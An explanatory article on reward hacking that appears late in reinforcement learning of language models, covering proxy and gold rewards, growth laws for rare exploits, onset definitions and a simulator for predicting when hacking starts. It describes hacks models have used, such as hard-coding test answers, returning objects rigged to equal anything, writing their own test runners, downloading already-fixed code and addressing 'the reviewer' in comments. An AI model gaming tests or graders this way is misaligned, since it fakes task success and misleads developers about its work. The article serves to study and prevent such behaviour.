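# Reward hacking that appears late in training, and how to choose checkpoints

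## Proxy rewards, checkpoints and the problem of late exploitation

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score without doing the intended task. It arises because designers can rarely score what they want, so they score something close to it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of unit tests, small automatic checks on a program, which stand in for working code. It also describes an older case, in which a boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups and never finishes the race.

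A language model can train for a hundred steps or more with little visible hacking, then hack in over half of its answers sixty steps later. Most measurements of this come from experiments in which researchers planted the loophole themselves. This makes the hacking easy to count, but it is unclear how well the results apply to ordinary training.

### One step of training

Developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to give the kind of answers they want. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during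 training. It can be a few lines of algebra or a long episode in which the model edits files and runs commands.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), describes the training loop. At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy writes a group of rollouts for each one, 64 per question in that paper. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, and the algorithm uses these numbers to adjust the model's weights slightly, making the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable. Every so often, the program saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*. Because the policy changes at every step, a team can later retest, go back to or release only the versions it saved.

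The loopholes are in the scoring. A common scorer is a *reward model*, a neural network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which one they prefer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Reinforcement learning then pushes r as high as it can, even when that leads to kinds of answers that nobody compared.

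When a computer can check the result, developers instead use a *programmatic verifier*, a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward can be very simple. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) gave code half a point for compiling and three more points for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that they had deliberately left open to exploitation. No such program exists for open-ended work such as medical advice, so developers often have another language model grade the answers against a written rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this setup.

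GRPO normalizes each rollout's score by subtracting the average for its group, meaning all rollouts for the same prompt, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight rollouts passes the tests and scores 1 while the other seven score 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The passing rollout then gets a normalized score of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every normalized score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training therefore reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare. This is true even if the rollout passed by cheating, so a rare exploit can grow into the usual behaviour.

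### Proxy reward and gold reward

In a hypothetical coding task, the prompt asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the training tests check that [4, 9, 7] gives 7, [8, 2] gives 2 and [6, 1, 5] gives 5. A correct function passes, but so does one that returns the last number in the list, because that is the right answer in all three tests. A function that stores the three lists with their answers and returns 0 for anything else also passes. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, recorded a more blatant trick in their own coding runs, where the model's program returned an object built to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

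The share of those three tests that a program passes is the *proxy reward*, the score that training maximizes. Suppose the trainer also has fifty other lists, each with five different positive numbers in random order, and never uses them in training. The share of these that a program gets right is the *gold reward*, which represents the intended goal. The correct function has a gold reward of 1.0. The last-number function scores about 0.2, since the last of five numbers is the second largest one time in five, and the stored answers score 0. All three have a proxy reward of 1.0, so GRPO does not favor the correct function over the other two.

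Such a gap can arise without anyone planting it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes agents that were asked to fix a software bug from a bug report. Some downloaded the published version, in which the bug was already fixed, from the internet. The tests passed, but the score didn't measure whether the model could have found the fix itself.

A gold reward is usually a proxy too, though a better one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. Wang and colleagues instead took a judge's ordinary score as the clean reward and created a proxy by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a planted feature, such as the model praising its own answer. In both set-ups, researchers can watch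 the two rewards diverge. In ordinary training there is often no gold measure to compare against, only what people or monitoring tools happen to notice in the rollouts.

The *hack rate* is the share of rollouts that earn proxy reward by exploitation. The two studies here define a hack differently, so their hack rates are not directly comparable. Beigi and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold tests. This rule counts the stored answers above as a hack, but not the last-number function. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, the model could write its own test-running function. They count a rollout as a hack if that function is rigged, even when the code also solves the problem or the rigging gains no reward.

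A related term, *overoptimization*, describes a stretch of training, rather than a single rollout, in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Reward hacking can occur without overoptimization, since a policy can hack on some prompts while improving on enough others to keep the average gold reward rising.

### KL divergence

Researchers also need to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and they usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible response, this takes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

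If a model can only solve a task honestly or cheat on a given prompt, and training raises the probability of cheating from 1% to 50%, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61 nats. It would be 0.14 nats if cheating had risen only to 10%, and 4.61 nats if it had risen to 100%. The order of the two policies matters, since swapping old and new in the 50% case gives 0.64 nats.

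The number measures the size of a change, not whether the change is harmful. If "cheats" were replaced with "opens with a greeting", the number would still be 1.61 nats, though the change would be harmless.

KL divergence tends to grow during training. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it rose throughout, and when unconstrained it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A *KL budget* is a limit on this divergence, which a team can set with a stopping rule or a penalty. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts 0.04 times an estimate of the divergence from the quantity that training maximizes. This penalty is optional, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many GRPO implementations set it to zero.

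### Dating the start of exploitation

*Onset* is the first step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold. Researchers set this threshold at very different levels. Deng and colleagues wait until at least 50% of rollouts contain a hack. Beigi and colleagues require 25% at two consecutive evaluations. In a blog post on early indicators of reward hacking, the research group EleutherAI checks whether a model's rate for a given type of exploit goes above 10%, a figure it says it picked arbitrarily. A team that wants an early alarm might prefer about 2%.

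Here is an invented run, with an evaluation every twenty steps:

| Step | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 | 220 | 240 | 260 | 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 38% | 55% | 71% |

Exploitation starts at step 140 with a threshold of 2% and at step 180 with a threshold of 10%. The rate first passes 25% at step 200 but drops back at the next evaluation, so a rule requiring two consecutive evaluations above 25% puts the start at step 240, which can't be confirmed until the evaluation at step 260. A 50% threshold puts the start at step 260. These four rules give starting points spread over 120 steps for the same run, so a claim that a warning sign "came 40 steps before onset" means little without the rule used to define onset.

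How much the definition of onset matters depends on the shape of the curve. Wang and colleagues tested twelve definitions on their real runs, in which a small model (Qwen3-4B) trained against judges with planted biases. Each definition required both a minimum gap between proxy and clean reward and a minimum share of the planted feature among the top-scoring answers. They combined three values for the gap with four for the share (15% to 30%). In a run where the judge favoured certain closing phrases in health advice, all twelve onsets fell between steps 91 and 95. In another, where the judge favoured a rigid three-part layout, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. The layout was hard for the model to produce and the model adopted it slowly, so onset could not be pinned to a single step.

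The spacing of the checkpoints blurs the date further. EleutherAI measured real exploit rates of 1.1% at checkpoint 25, 6.6% at checkpoint 44, 35% at checkpoint 76, 44% at checkpoint 100 and 61% at checkpoint 228. A threshold of 2% puts the start at checkpoint 44. Thresholds of 10% and 25% both put it at checkpoint 76, simply because there was no measurement in between, and 50% puts it at checkpoint 228. (That model learned from worked examples of exploits and not by reinforcement learning, so its curve is a guide to the measuring problem and not to how fast hacking grows under a reward.)

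### What a late start does to the choice of checkpoint

The checkpoint with the highest training reward can be much worse at the intended task than an earlier one. In the main experiment of Beigi and colleagues, a coding run with three known holes in the test program, the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Sustained hacking, which they defined as 25% hacking at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. Choosing by training reward would have picked a model with about a quarter of the peak gold pass rate.

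An early check would not have helped much either. An evaluation at step 100 could have correctly found that model good, but the result would have applied only to the policy at that step, and further training kept changing the policy. The gold score also began to fall about sixty steps before the hack rate reached its threshold, so even a team that watched the hack rate closely could have trained past the best checkpoint without noticing.

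The standard remedy in machine learning for models that get worse with more training is *early stopping*, which means tracking a held-out measure and ending the run or returning to an earlier checkpoint when that measure stops improving. Early stopping works against reward hacking only if the held-out measure doesn't share the reward's flaw. New prompts scored by the same exploitable tests aren't enough, because an exploit that works on the training prompts will often work on the new ones too, and the held-out score will keep rising with the training score.

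Developers also encounter this problem outside experiments that plant it deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. In February 2026, the company caught a case sooner, during reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the training environments to keep it from relearning them.

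## How a rare exploit grows into the usual behaviour

Reinforcement learning can take an exploit from one rollout in a thousand to nearly all of them, and on a graph most of that rise appears near the end. A short calculation shows why. For a single prompt, let p be the probability that a rollout uses the exploit. Suppose the rollouts that use it earn D more reward on average than the others.

The calculation is easier with the log odds, z = log(p/(1−p)), than with p. At p = 50% the log odds are 0, at 1% they are −4.6 and at 0.1% they are −6.9. A language model computes a number called a logit for each option and converts the logits into probabilities, so with two options z is the difference between the logits. Training changes z, and p changes at the rate dp/dt = p(1−p) × dz/dt. When p is near 0 or 1, it changes slowly even if z is changing quickly.

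### Three growth laws

The simplest assumption is that every update multiplies the odds of the exploit by the same factor. The log odds z then rise in a straight line, dz/dt = D, in units of time that absorb the learning rate. Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, for a gene with a constant advantage. An exploit that starts in a fraction p₀ of rollouts reaches half of them after a time of log((1−p₀)/p₀)/D, or about log(1/p₀)/D when p₀ is small. Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start adds only about 2.3/D to that time.

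Actual training amplifies rare behaviour more slowly, because it learns only from what the policy samples. The research group Geodesic shows this in a toy model of plain policy gradient, which moves the weights in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Each option's logit rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage, where the advantage is the option's reward minus the current average. For the exploit, the advantage is D(1−p), since the average already includes the exploit's own share. This gives dz/dt = D p(1−p), up to a factor of two that can be absorbed into the unit of time. The exploit's probability then takes a time of about 1/(D p₀) to reach one half, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

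GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. If rewards differ between rollouts only because of the exploit, that standard deviation is D√(p(1−p)), and dividing by it gives dz/dt = √(p(1−p)). The time to half is about 2/√p₀, so an exploit ten times rarer takes about three times as long. Because D cancels, an exploit that earns a tiny bonus grows as fast as one that earns a large bonus, as long as other differences in reward aren't much larger than the bonus.

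With D = 1, the exact solutions give these times to reach half of all rollouts:

| Growth law | Start at 10% | Start at 1% | Start at 0.1% | Share of the wait from 0.1% spent below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant selection | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 68% |
| Rewards scaled by standard deviation | 5.3 | 20 | 63 | 92% |
| Plain policy gradient | 13 | 108 | 1,013 | 99% |

The time units differ between the laws, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The last column shows why the curves look flat and then steep. Under constant selection, going from 0.1% to 1% takes about as long as going from 1% to 10%, but adds only 0.9 percentage points instead of nine. The bend in the curve is just where the same steady growth becomes large enough to see.

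Under plain policy gradient and under scaled rewards, the log odds also rise faster and faster, because an exploit that appears more often gets more reinforcement. Under plain policy gradient, the first doubling, from 0.1% to 0.2%, takes about half the time the exploit needs to become common. Each later doubling takes about half as long as the one before, until the exploit is common. A team that checked the hack rate halfway through would see 0.2% and could easily mistake it for noise.

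### Planted keywords in a small model

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that allow a rough test of these laws. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. It asked the model for a story about an ancient forest and, without telling the model, gave extra reward whenever the story contained a chosen word. A word search can detect this "exploit", so nobody has to judge whether a story counts as a hack. Including one word is far simpler than most real exploits, which may take several correct actions in a row.

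Each word got its own run. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are Prime Intellect's, and the other three are calculated from the growth laws. Each law has one free parameter, the amount of progress per step, which is set so that the law's proportional errors balance out over the five words.

| Word | Starting rate | Measured steps to 50% | Constant selection | Scaled rewards | Plain policy gradient |
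|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 30 | 24 | 17 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 39 | 44 | 52 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 42 | 54 | 78 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 47.7% at step 100 | 46 | 75 | 149 |

(For "Tuesday", the calculated values are the steps to 47.7%.)

The law for scaled rewards is the most accurate, with errors of at most about a third. Constant selection is off by more than half for "Tuesday", and plain policy gradient's predictions are too fast for the common words and too slow for the rare ones.

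No single law quite fits the relationship between starting rate and waiting time, though. Constant selection fits the two most common words almost perfectly on their own, at 4.4 steps per unit of log odds, but the same setting predicts 24, 25 and 28 steps for "ocean", "copper" and "Tuesday", which is far too few. Prime Intellect also sees a change at a starting rate of about 1%. Above that rate, each doubling saves roughly three to five steps. Below it, an early search phase takes up most of the time. The post says the relationship flattens below 1%, but in its own numbers the waits mostly get longer there, with the drop from 0.31% to 0.16% adding more than 55 steps.

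### How often a batch contains the exploit

The growth laws treat training as a smooth average over infinitely many rollouts, but real batches are finite and usually contain no example of a rare exploit. In a batch of 128 rollouts, a word with a starting rate of 7.81% appears in about ten rollouts, and a word at 1.56% appears in about two. "Tuesday" appears in about one story every five batches, so about 82% of the early batches don't contain it, and updates on those batches can't reinforce it.

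The exploit first appears after only about five batches. Most of the delay comes afterwards, because one appearance moves the log odds only a little and the next may be another five batches away.

Small groups also limit how much GRPO amplifies a rare success. If exactly one rollout in a group of G uses the exploit, its normalized score is √(G−1), or 7.9 in a group of 64, and the score can't go higher however rare the exploit is. Once the exploit's rate p is well below 1/G, almost every group that contains the exploit contains it only once, so the average push on z is about p√(G−1), which is proportional to p, as in plain policy gradient. The square-root law therefore holds only while p is above roughly 1/G, or 12% for groups of eight and 1.6% for groups of 64. Below that, the wait again grows roughly as 1/p, and larger groups shorten it.

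Whether a run ends in hacking also depends on luck. Geodesic simulated many runs from the same starting point with RLOO, which matches GRPO without the division by the standard deviation if each batch gets only one update. With small batches and large steps, the runs had very different outcomes, depending on what the policy happened to sample in the first few steps. Some starting points that looked safe under the smooth equation still led to hacking in some runs. One training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that another run with the same settings will also avoid it.

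Chance also affects the starting rates in the keyword experiment. The published rates are all multiples of 1/640, after rounding, which suggests that Prime Intellect counted words in 640 stories, or a multiple of that. If it used 640 stories, "Tuesday" appeared in one of them, and its true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.004% to 0.9%. Five words with rates this uncertain can't establish which growth law is right.

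The words also differ in how easily they fit into a forest story. "Copper" fits easily, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it changed little else in the text. "Tuesday" doesn't, so the model had to write a different sort of story around it. With "Tuesday" rewarded, the share of stories with "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. So "Tuesday" may have been slow partly because it was awkward to fit in, not only because it was rare. This would also explain why "copper" took about as long as "ocean" despite starting lower.

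Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks only take longer to grow. Its data support this for hacks as rare as about one rollout in 640. A whole run of 100 steps contains only 12,800 rollouts, so an exploit that occurs in one rollout in a million would have about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger reinforcement learning run, with over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, in which an exploit that rare would appear about 100 times.

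An exploit that appears now and then may still not become the usual behaviour. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that play games in which a familiar action, using a key, usually works and the alternative, a hammer, is sometimes better. When the models rarely tried the hammer, training kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. Rare exploits could die out in the same way if the occasional reward raises their probability less than the many other updates lower it. It therefore seems too strong to say, as a general rule, that a rare exploit will grow, only slowly.

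### Competition from the intended task

Most training rewards something besides the exploit, and this changes how fast the exploit grows. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward that rollouts earn on the intended task, and suppose that this part of the reward is independent of whether they exploit. With scaled rewards, the growth law becomes

dz/dt = D p(1−p) / √(σ² + D² p(1−p)).

When σ is zero, this reduces to the square-root law. When σ is large, it is close to plain policy gradient with D replaced by D/σ. For an exploit worth 0.5 points that appears in 1% of rollouts, a σ of 0.2 slows growth by a factor of about four. The exploit should therefore grow fastest when all rollouts do equally well on the intended task, whether they all succeed or all fail.

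Prime Intellect found roughly this pattern. In these runs, the prompts asked for a short text that followed up to nine rules, such as no commas, only lowercase letters and exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for following the rules and a hidden score for the planted word, "silver". The company varied how it calculated the visible score.

| How the visible score worked | What the visible score did | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
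|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule or score nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | At 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word took longest to spread when the model could steadily improve at the visible task. Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited learning signal, since each rollout provides little more information than whether it did better or worse than its group. The formula above makes this idea more specific, but it depends on the algorithm rescaling the rewards or the update. Without that, an independent visible score would add noise but wouldn't slow the exploit on average.

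The evidence for a safe middle level of difficulty is fairly weak. Prime Intellect gives one result per setting, and the two settings with a gradually improving score are 19 steps apart, which is more than the gap between the nine-rule average and either of the settings where the visible score began at its maximum. The all-or-nothing setting also beat the other two flat settings by 9 and 13 steps, which the formula doesn't explain.

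Attempts to forbid the exploit could backfire. When Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the word spread more readily. The rule was so hard to follow that the visible score stopped improving, so the model could gain only from the hidden reward. In another test, the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. With that instruction, "silver" took off at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of 66 in a model with three billion parameters. Mentioning metals may have made metal words more likely despite the "do not", but this is only the company's guess. These small models may also follow instructions much less reliably than large ones.

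Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within a group of rollouts. The variance stayed near zero while "silver" was rare, climbed steeply over about 20 steps as the word approached half of the rollouts, and fell back to zero once nearly every rollout contained it. In every run that hacked, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when 34% to 58% of rollouts contained the word. A peak near 50% is expected because the variance of an all-or-nothing reward is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the share of rollouts that earn it. The measurement confirms that the learning signal for the exploit is strongest during the steep part of the curve. A team that waited for the peak would have a model that already hacks about half the time.

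### Hacks against correct answers

So far, "the rest" has included both correct answers and failures. We need to separate them to explain how a model can first learn to do a task properly and then stop doing so. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and has a hack that always works, so an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average and a hack earns 1. If honest attempts and hacks are equally likely at the start, the model shifts to hacking. If hacks start out much rarer, it learns the honest approach first, then switches to the hack after enough further training.

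The hack takes over late because its advantage shrinks as honest attempts become common. Early on, when most rollouts fail, the average reward is close to zero, so the hack and the honest approach both have a large advantage. Training reinforces the honest approach more because the policy samples it more. Once most attempts are honest, the average reward is 0.8 and the hack's advantage is only 0.2. Under plain policy gradient, a hack then takes about five times as long to grow from 1% of rollouts to half as it would if the honest approach earned nothing. Its advantage is still positive, so it keeps growing while the benchmark scores look good. Geodesic offers this as an aid to intuition, not as proof that large models behave this way, but it matches the late exploitation that developers have seen.

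In the toy model the hack earns more than honest work. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask what happens when both earn exactly the same. Their verifier gives 1 to every correct answer and also to some wrong ones, which they call hacks, and 0 to everything else. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The paper follows the log odds of hacks against correct answers, L = log(q/(1−q)), during smooth, noise-free training:

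dL/dt = a(1−a) × [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

Each s is an average direction in the space of the model's weights. Moving the weights along s_H raises the log probability of hacks fastest, and s_G and s_N do the same for correct and rejected answers. The dot between two brackets is a dot product, which is positive when two directions point roughly the same way and negative when they point roughly opposite ways.

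The last term in the equation is the *hack bias*. Hacks contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. The dot product is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, the leakage is positive if learning to produce programs that run helps a coding model write programs with stored answers more than it helps it write real solutions. Negative leakage works against the hack bias and can reverse the growth.

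Whether a rare hack grows depends heavily on leakage, as the simplest possible policy shows. This policy has one logit for correct answers, one for hacks and one for rejected answers, with nothing shared between them. The dot product is then −1 and the squared length is 2, so the bracket equals 2q − 1, and the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. In this model, a rare hack with no reward advantage would lose ground to correct answers and never overtake them, because training reinforces whichever of two equally rewarded behaviours is more common.

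A rare hack can take over only if it earns more reward than correct answers or benefits from something that responses share. Real networks share almost all their weights between responses and between prompts, so hacking could plausibly spread from hard prompts to easier ones. When the model can't find a correct answer, hacks are the only answers accepted, so training reinforces them. The model can then start hacking on prompts that it would otherwise have solved.

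A growing hacked share doesn't have to mean fewer correct answers. Moya and colleagues show that reward rises while correctness falls exactly when, at some point in training,

a × dq/dt > (1−q) × da/dt.

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers overall. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and a fifth of those are hacks, so 48% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 66% and the hacked share to 25%, correct answers rise to 49.5%. If the hacked share rises to 30% instead, correct answers fall to 46.2%. The reward is 0.66 in both cases, and a chart of training reward would look the same. (The paper also proves that nothing in the training record alone can reveal the difference.)

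The equation describes the direction of change at one moment. It can't forecast a takeover many steps ahead, because the directions s_H, s_G and s_N change as the model learns. Measuring these directions also requires first labelling which accepted answers are hacks. The predicted pattern did appear in a language model, where verifier reward rose as correctness fell. Adding a correction based on audited answers reversed the trend.

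### How traits spread without being rewarded

An exploit often comes with habits that nobody rewards directly, such as thinking about how the grader works. These can grow too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to track the average of a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait with score s, the average changes in one training step by

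ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs],

where ω is the new probability of a response divided by its old probability. The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait became more likely. The second term covers changes in the score of a given response. It is zero for anything visible in the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it.

For an exploit that a rollout either uses or doesn't use, the equation becomes Δp = p(ω̄ − 1), where ω̄ is the average factor by which the update multiplies the probability of exploiting rollouts. If ω̄ is 1.2, a hack rate of 1% becomes 1.2%. The growth laws at the start of this section differ in how ω̄ depends on p. A trait can also have ω̄ above 1 because it tends to occur in responses that earn reward for other reasons.

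Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer, and the hint was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then gave each model new questions with wrong hints and measured how much changing the hint changed the answer. After only 100 updates of 16 questions each, models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Rewarding only correct answers left no loophole in the usual sense, but copying the hint earned enough reward to become the model's habit.

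The Price equation closely tracked the measured change in all these runs. This is expected, because the equation is an identity and must hold if its terms are measured exactly. The experiment shows that a team can estimate the terms from a limited number of samples and so trace which steps made a trait more common. However, calculating ω requires the model from after the update, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can predict the trait's growth.

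Forecasting requires a theory of where the advantage comes from, and some researchers have started to build one for *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would score well and acts on it. A model can hack its reward without thinking about reward at all, as the boat that circles for power-ups does. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example if it considers hard-coding the tests but decides against it because a grader might notice.

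*Physics of RL* gives a toy model of how reward-seeking might spread. In each rollout, the policy either reasons about reward or relies on task-specific habits, and the log odds of reward-seeking grow much as in the replicator equation. But the advantage D, the gap in skill between the two approaches, changes during training because both improve with practice, each faster the more the policy uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more skilled and the task-specific habits don't catch up too quickly, or if it improves so much faster that it overtakes them. Otherwise the gap closes before reward-seeking has spread.

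When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one can carry over to others. Task-specific habits carry over poorly, while reasoning about what a grader will reward could be useful everywhere. If this reward-seeking carries over at least as well as task-specific habits do, adding environments favours it, even when it is very rare at the start. In the simulations, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to dominate rose as a power of its initial rarity. A model that had learned to think about graders elsewhere could also try an exploit much more often in an environment where that exploit had been almost absent.

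These results come from equations with convenient assumptions, including that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. The post calls this unrealistic and proposes experiments on language models to check the dynamics. One reader objected that if reward-seeking is only an addition to the task-specific skill, training creates little pressure for the extra learning it requires.

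Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes the idea closer to real training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers have checked it on several language-model training setups. They want to identify which pressures make unwanted traits more common, so that developers can design remedies that target those pressures.

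## What makes exploitation start earlier or later

An exploit's starting rate affects when it takes over, but so can the developer's choices about how fast the model learns, how many rollouts it writes for each prompt and the order of the prompts. In the largest test of these choices so far, SimHack (October 2026), Deng and colleagues did 325 reinforcement learning runs with 33 recipes on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. They define onset as the point where the hack rate reaches 50%.

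Every run used medium or hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. In 305 of the runs, the model could write its own test-running function, because the prompt named run_tests() but didn't show its code. In the other 20, the prompt asked for minimal code that passed the examples shown. The reward check accepted any program that passed those examples, which let the model memorize them.

### Simulating a run before training

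The 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, so few teams could afford to compare recipes this way. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that predicts the onset for a recipe nobody has run yet. It contains no language model. For each training prompt, it stores three probabilities: that the policy answers correctly, that it hacks, and that it does something else. A simulated run works like this:

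1. The starting probabilities come from rollouts of the model before reinforcement learning, 1,024 per prompt for the run_tests() loophole.
2. At each step, the simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules and draws a random outcome for each rollout.
3. It scores each outcome as GRPO would.
4. It uses these scores to update the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts that weren't in the batch.
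5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run.

A hundred such runs with different random draws give a range of likely onsets.

Only the update in step 4 has to be learned. Let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the log odds of hacking, measured against "something else", on one prompt. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

Δ_new = Δ + η(AΔ + b),

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. A strengthens or weakens shifts that have already happened, while b adds new ones. Correct answers have a Δ of their own, which changes in the same way.

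A hack on one prompt can also make hacks on other prompts more likely. The simulator gives each prompt a few short lists of numbers that describe how strongly it affects other prompts and how strongly it reacts to them. With 992 prompts and two behaviours each, using a separate number for every possible influence would require almost four million numbers. Deng and colleagues fit the lists to a handful of real runs, choosing the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

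In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of one recipe on the 0.6B model, then predicted the onset for eight recipes on the 4B model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator put all eight recipes in the right order. For comparison, using five real runs of each recipe to predict five other runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

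The simulator did less well at predicting early onsets, which matter more to a team that wants to stop training before hacking starts. For predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have begun hacking, it scored 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs (lower is better).

It also takes more compute than it first appears to. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the 4B model at about 49 hours each. But estimating the starting probabilities takes about a million more rollouts, roughly as many as twenty average training runs of the 4B model produce. Generating rollouts takes less compute than training on them, though, and a team has to do this only once per starting model.

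A more basic limit is that the simulator needs reference runs with the same prompts and a detector for the hack, so a team can't use it to find a loophole that nobody has noticed. A team that knows about a loophole would usually do better to close it, though Deng and colleagues argue that this gets harder as training environments grow more complex.

### How much identical recipes can differ

The 23.5% error of the real runs reflects chance differences between runs. Deng and colleagues trained the 4B model ten times with each recipe, changing only the *seed*, the number that sets a run's random choices. They repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the median onsets. Although the groups differed only by chance, their medians were 45% apart on average for one recipe.

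| Recipe | Difference between two groups of five runs | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 17% | 13% |
| Random order, second version | 28% | 14% |
| Most hack-prone prompts first | 27% | 8% |
| Most hack-prone prompts last | 45% | 18% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9% | 10% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 40% | 19% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 22% | 8% |
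| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row probably mean that the runs with the lower learning rate never reached a 50% hack rate. When that happens, the researchers set the onset to the last step, so it is easy to predict exactly. Without these runs, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

The simulator may be about as accurate as this test can show. If the researchers had compared averages instead of medians, each group of five would differ from the average of all ten by half as much as the two groups differ from each other. Even someone who knew all ten results would then have an error of about 12%.

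With this much variation, one run per recipe can't show that a recipe delays hacking by 20%. Even medians of five runs often put the eight recipes in the wrong order. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), which compares ways to suppress reward hacking, calls multiple seeds "critical" to understanding how well an intervention works. Several of the experiments below report a single run per setting, so only large differences in their results mean much.

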